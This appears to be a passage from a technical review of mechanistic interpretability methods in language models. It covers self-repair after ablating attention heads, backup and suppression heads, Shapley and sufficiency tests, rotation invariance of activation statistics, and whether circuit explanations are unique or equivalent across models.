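If the logit is 10, the head adds 0.5 to it, and $S/S' = 1.02$, removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. The network makes up for 0.19 of the lost 0.5 without any other component responding. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for 30% of self-repair. The effect of normalisation depends on how the head is removed. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the divisor always fell when they replaced the head's output with zeros, but only 91% of the time when they replaced it with the head's output from unrelated text.

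Other heads normally make the answer less likely by lowering the logit of a name that earlier heads have already copied. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), the name movers' output increases these heads' attention to the name and decreases the backup heads' attention to it. Removing the name movers therefore weakens the suppression and strengthens the backups.

Suppression can weaken after an ablation even if no other component holds a copy of the lost information. Suppose a suppressing head subtracts 40% of what a name mover adds to a logit. A name mover with a direct contribution of 1 then raises the logit by only 0.6 overall, and removing it lowers the logit by 0.6. Ablation gives the right total effect here, and the direct contribution overstates it.

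Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separate these sources of repair with an exact accounting:

$$\text{loss} = \text{removed contribution} - \text{weaker suppression} - \text{backup response} - \text{normalisation}$$

Removing the ten strongest name-retrieving heads in GPT-2 XL led to 0.97 logits of repair. Backups supplied 0.51 of this, weaker suppression 0.32 and normalisation 0.14.

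They then compared Pythia models of different sizes after removing heads with similar total contributions. In two further conditions, they held selected heads at their normal outputs so that those heads could not respond.

| Model | Removed contribution | Loss | Loss with backups held | Loss with backups and suppression held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
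| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, the removal slightly improved the answer, so someone relying on the ablation would conclude that these heads are useless or harmful. In the largest, about two thirds of the loss reached the output. On this evidence, single ablations mislead most in small models, which are also the easiest to study. But Gupta and colleagues tested only IOI prompts, and the large models still had protective backup responses. These involved more heads, and some of the heads' responses may have cancelled out.

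### Do the backups switch on?

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that supposed "backups", components thought to start working when another fails, were already responding to that other component before anyone removed it. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half of the total effect on the answer. They then changed those neurons' activations in steps, from the normal value ($\lambda = 1$) through a neutral midpoint ($\lambda = 0$) to the value for the opposite statement ($\lambda = -1$), and measured how much each later component $r$ contributed to the answer at each step.

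If a component switches on only after enough of the signal has gone, its contribution should stay flat and then rise. Instead, it usually followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

With $\mathrm{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -1$, for example, the contribution is 0 in the intact model and 1 at the midpoint. The component appears to switch on, but two parts of its contribution were cancelling each other in the intact model. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, which means that those components counteracted the main neurons. Lines fitted to three steps predicted the steps in between reasonably well ($R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91).

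Ahmad and colleagues also tested the IOI heads in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed such a line, all with negative slopes. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the effect in the true-or-false task. This is much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, but swapping one value for its opposite doesn't necessarily shorten the final vector as removing a head does.

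The inference from ablation still fails when the response is a straight line. In the example above, neuron 2 computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - h_1)$, which also rises in a straight line as $h_1$ falls from 1 to 0, and neuron 2 is still a perfect backup. Whether we call neuron 2 a backup or a counterweight, removing neuron 1 alone doesn't show that neuron 1 normally supplies the whole output.

### Joint ablation, Shapley values and sufficiency

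One remedy is to remove several components together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and about 490,000 groups of three. Testing pairs also misses any function that three heads can each perform, because the third head still performs it when the other two are removed.

Shapley values divide the total effect among the components. Each component's share is the average effect of removing it, taken over all possible removal orders. With two interchangeable neurons, the first removal has no effect and the second has the full effect, so each neuron gets ½. If the output requires both neurons, the first removal has the full effect and the second has none, so each neuron again gets ½. The shares therefore don't distinguish the two cases. Ten interchangeable neurons get a tenth each, which can make an essential signal look like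 ten minor ones.

A sufficiency test keeps one component, or a small group, and removes the rest. Either of two interchangeable neurons passes this test alone. The test misses components that work only together, but single ablations detect them, so the two methods complement each other. Gong and colleagues cite 2025 work by Hang Chen and others that combined both kinds of intervention to recover redundant paths.

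| Test | Runs for 144 heads | Result for two interchangeable neurons | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one | 144 | 0 and 0 | Misses both neurons |
| Remove two | 10,296 | 1 for the pair | Misses larger redundant groups |
| Exact Shapley values | about 2 × 10⁴³ | ½ and ½ | Same result if both neurons are necessary |
| Keep one, remove the rest | 144 | 1 and 1 | Misses components that only work together |
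| Conditional co-ablation | about 280 | 1 for the second neuron, once the first is gone | Needs a known set to remove first |

A run here is one pass over the test prompts. In practice, researchers estimate Shapley values from a sample of orders. The sufficiency test takes little compute, but a network with 143 of its 144 heads removed is so unlike the trained one that the result may mean little.

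The last row is Gong and colleagues' method, which starts from a set of known heads chosen by the researcher, such as the name movers. It measures the effect of removing each remaining head, once with the known heads present and once without them, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen documented backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. When Gong and colleagues instead removed three other heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

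The method is less convincing outside this well-studied case. Its scores agreed with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 tests with other head types and prompts, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

Some mechanisms seem to have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit it had found for telling living from non-living things in four models, then ran the same search on what was left. The search found almost nothing that could make the distinction, though it could have missed a backup spread over many connections.

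If ablating a single component has no effect, we can therefore conclude only that the network doesn't need it on these inputs while everything else is in place. The same limit applies to Hinostroza and colleagues' removals of single layers. A damaging ablation doesn't show that a component isn't redundant, either. In Casper and colleagues' example of two copies of a neuron with outgoing weights of 50 and −49, deleting either does great damage, although one neuron could replace both.

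### "This statistic of the activations describes the model"

This assumes that the statistic doesn't depend on which of many equivalent sets of weights the model has. In a ReLU layer, those weights can differ in the order and scale of the neurons. The running vector of a Transformer allows much more freedom, because no nonlinear function acts on its entries one by one. We can rotate the vector if we also adjust the weights that write to it and read from it. RMSNorm only divides by the vector's length, so it allows any rotation once we absorb its learned scales into neighbouring weights. LayerNorm allows only rotations that keep the mean of the entries unchanged.

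In *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, Karasan (2026) used such rotations to test parallel analysis, a common way to decide how many principal components to keep. The method shuffles each column of the activation matrix separately, which destroys the correlations between columns, and recomputes the principal components. It keeps the leading original components as long as their variance exceeds a high percentile of the variance after shuffling.

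An example with two columns shows the problem. Suppose all the variance lies along one direction, and we describe it first with an axis along that direction and then with axes rotated by 45 degrees.

| Coordinates | Variances of the two columns | Largest component before shuffling | After shuffling | Components kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rotated by 45° | ½ and ½ | 1 | about ½ | 1 |

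In the original coordinates there is no correlation to destroy, so shuffling changes nothing and the component isn't larger than its reference. In the rotated coordinates the two columns are perfectly correlated, and shuffling splits the variance between them. In general, if $S$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the average covariance matrix after shuffling is

$$\mathbb{E}[S^{\text{shuffled}}] = \mathrm{diag}(S)$$

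A rotation leaves the variances of the principal components unchanged but alters the diagonal of $S$.

Karasan tested five small language models on three question-answering datasets, using the models' activations to predict whether a passage contained the evidence needed for an answer. In a control that only centred the activations, rotation changed the number of selected components in 1,141 of 1,200 passages, even though the variances of the actual components were identical up to rounding error.

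The complete procedure also divides each column by its standard deviation and compares the resulting score with a fixed threshold. Across 75 combinations of model, dataset and rotation, rotation changed a median of 26% of decisions. Repeating the analysis with a different random shuffle but no rotation changed none of 1,200 decisions.

The control proves that the reference is at fault, but the cause of the changed decisions is less certain. Dividing by standard deviations gives every column the same variance in any coordinates, which removes the effect in the table. But the division depends on the coordinates, so it can change the principal components directly. In the complete procedure, the component count changed by a median of only 2 from about 39. The score also separated the two kinds of passage only moderately well, so many passages were probably close enough to the threshold for a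 small change to flip the decision.

Two alternative scores changed by less than one part in ten million because, like CKA, they use only inner products between responses, which a rotation leaves unchanged. They also separated the passages about as well as the original score, without using the shuffled reference.

Karasan also proves that a better way of shuffling can't solve the problem when every rotation is allowed. If a procedure uses only these activations, keeps the distribution of values in every column, and treats all rotated coordinates alike, it must keep the distribution along every direction. Those distributions determine the whole cloud of points, including the correlations the procedure was supposed to destroy.

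A statistic must at least be invariant to rotation, as CKA is, but invariance alone doesn't make it informative. A statistic that returns the same number for every network is also invariant. Rotation invariance also doesn't guarantee the same result for other equivalent weights, such as those obtained by rescaling ReLU neurons.

A statistic that fails the test still describes one particular set of weights, so it may be useful for studying how training produced those weights. But it is misleading to treat it as a property of what the model computes.

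### "This explanation fits, so it is the mechanism"

This conclusion assumes that only one explanation can fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested the assumption on networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. One network computes XOR and has two hidden layers of three neurons each. An explanation has two parts: the algorithm the network runs and where in the network it runs. The researchers searched in both orders, starting with the algorithm or starting with the location.

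The first search starts by locating circuits, which are parts of the network that give the right output on their own, and then assigns a logical operation to each neuron. Many circuits reproduced XOR perfectly, and a single circuit often had several valid interpretations. Redundancy helps explain why there were many perfect circuits. In the example with two neurons that both compute $a$, keeping either one gives a perfect circuit, so the search accepts both "neuron 1 computes $a$" and "neuron 2 computes $a$".

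The second result can occur without duplicates. For example, the XOR network with hidden neurons $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$ outputs their sum. The two neurons are never active together, so the last step can be read as "at least one is active" or "exactly one is active" on all four inputs.

The other search starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that match its intermediate variables. For example, XOR could be "$a$ or $b$, but not both", or "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$". To check a match, the researchers replaced the neurons' activations with those from another input and tested whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Such an intervention can show what the last step in the example computes. If we make both hidden neurons active, the sum is 2, which is above the threshold of one half, so the network answers 1. Only "at least one is active" predicts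 this answer.

Even this stricter test left more than one explanation of Méloux and colleagues' network. They tried only two algorithms, and both matched perfectly, each in several places. Some of these matches are unsurprising, because if one layer merely passes a value to the next, replacing the value in either layer has the same effect, so the algorithm's variable fits both.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so it constrains an explanation much less than language does. But a large network also has far more subsets of neurons that an algorithm could appear to fit, too many to check. The directions that sparse autoencoders learn change with the random seed, which is another sign that several descriptions can fit one network.

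### Equivalent explanations

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues mention a pragmatic standard, under which an explanation is good enough if it lets us predict or control the network's behaviour. They also discuss stricter criteria for people who think understanding requires a unique explanation, and the option of requiring several complementary kinds of evidence.

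A more precise version of the reply is to look for an explanation only up to equivalence, which requires a rule for when two explanations are equivalent. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, proposed one in March 2026. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Since nobody can list all such networks, Sun and Toneva estimate the answer for a pair of models, without having to know either interpretation. Each round of their method has three steps:

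1. Make variants of each model by changing components that aren't part of its circuit for the task.
2. Check whether model 1 is at least as similar to its own variant as it is to model 2.
3. Do the same check for model 2.

Similarity here means how well a linear map can turn one model's activations into the other's, in both directions. If the two models share an interpretation, each check should succeed about half the time. With $s$ successes in $n$ rounds, the score is

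$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

In ten rounds, 20 successes give a score of 0, 13 give 0.7 and 10 give 1. Unlike a bare similarity index, this score doesn't require deciding how much similarity is enough, because it compares models with their own variants. But the score is also 1 if every check succeeds for model 1 and fails for model 2, even though the similarities distinguish the two models in that case.

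Sun and Toneva tested the method on networks that check whether ten numbers are a reordering of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms for this task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It also reflected how closely the algorithms were related, averaging 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

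They also compared language models on IOI. Average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies, which had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one across the Pythia models. Some pairs of smaller models from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva couldn't establish why. If the method is reliable, researchers could interpret a small model and apply the result to a larger one that the method shows has the same interpretation.

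Their theory supports using similarity in this way, with conditions. A large difference between representations implies different interpretations if the outputs are close and the representations track the outputs well. The guarantee that similar representations imply a shared interpretation weakens as the networks that implement an interpretation become more varied. For example, every network with the right outputs implements the empty interpretation "the network computes its output", however it works inside.

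The problem with ablation also affects this method, because a search that uses single ablations can leave backup heads out of the circuit. The method makes variants by changing components outside the circuit, so a variant with damaged backups would then count as an implementation of the same interpretation, although it would fail if someone removed the name movers.

How much an explanation has to leave out depends on which differences we ignore:

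| Networks treated as equivalent if they have | What the explanation must leave out |
|---|---|
| Weights related by function-preserving changes | The order, scale and number of copies of neurons, and the coordinates of the running vector |
| The same algorithm | Which components perform each step, and any component outside the circuit |
| The same output on every input | Everything that happens inside |

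An explanation used to predict answers doesn't need to identify which of two interchangeable heads supplies a name, or whether a third could replace them. These details matter a great deal when the aim is to remove an unwanted ability, because disabling only the active head may leave the ability intact.

Compression is a similar case. When Gupta and colleagues reduced the numerical precision of the retrieval heads' weights, 55% of the loss in the heads' contribution reached the output in Pythia-410M and 91% in Pythia-12B. Both models had solved almost every IOI prompt before compression, so an explanation that covered only their answers could not have predicted the difference.
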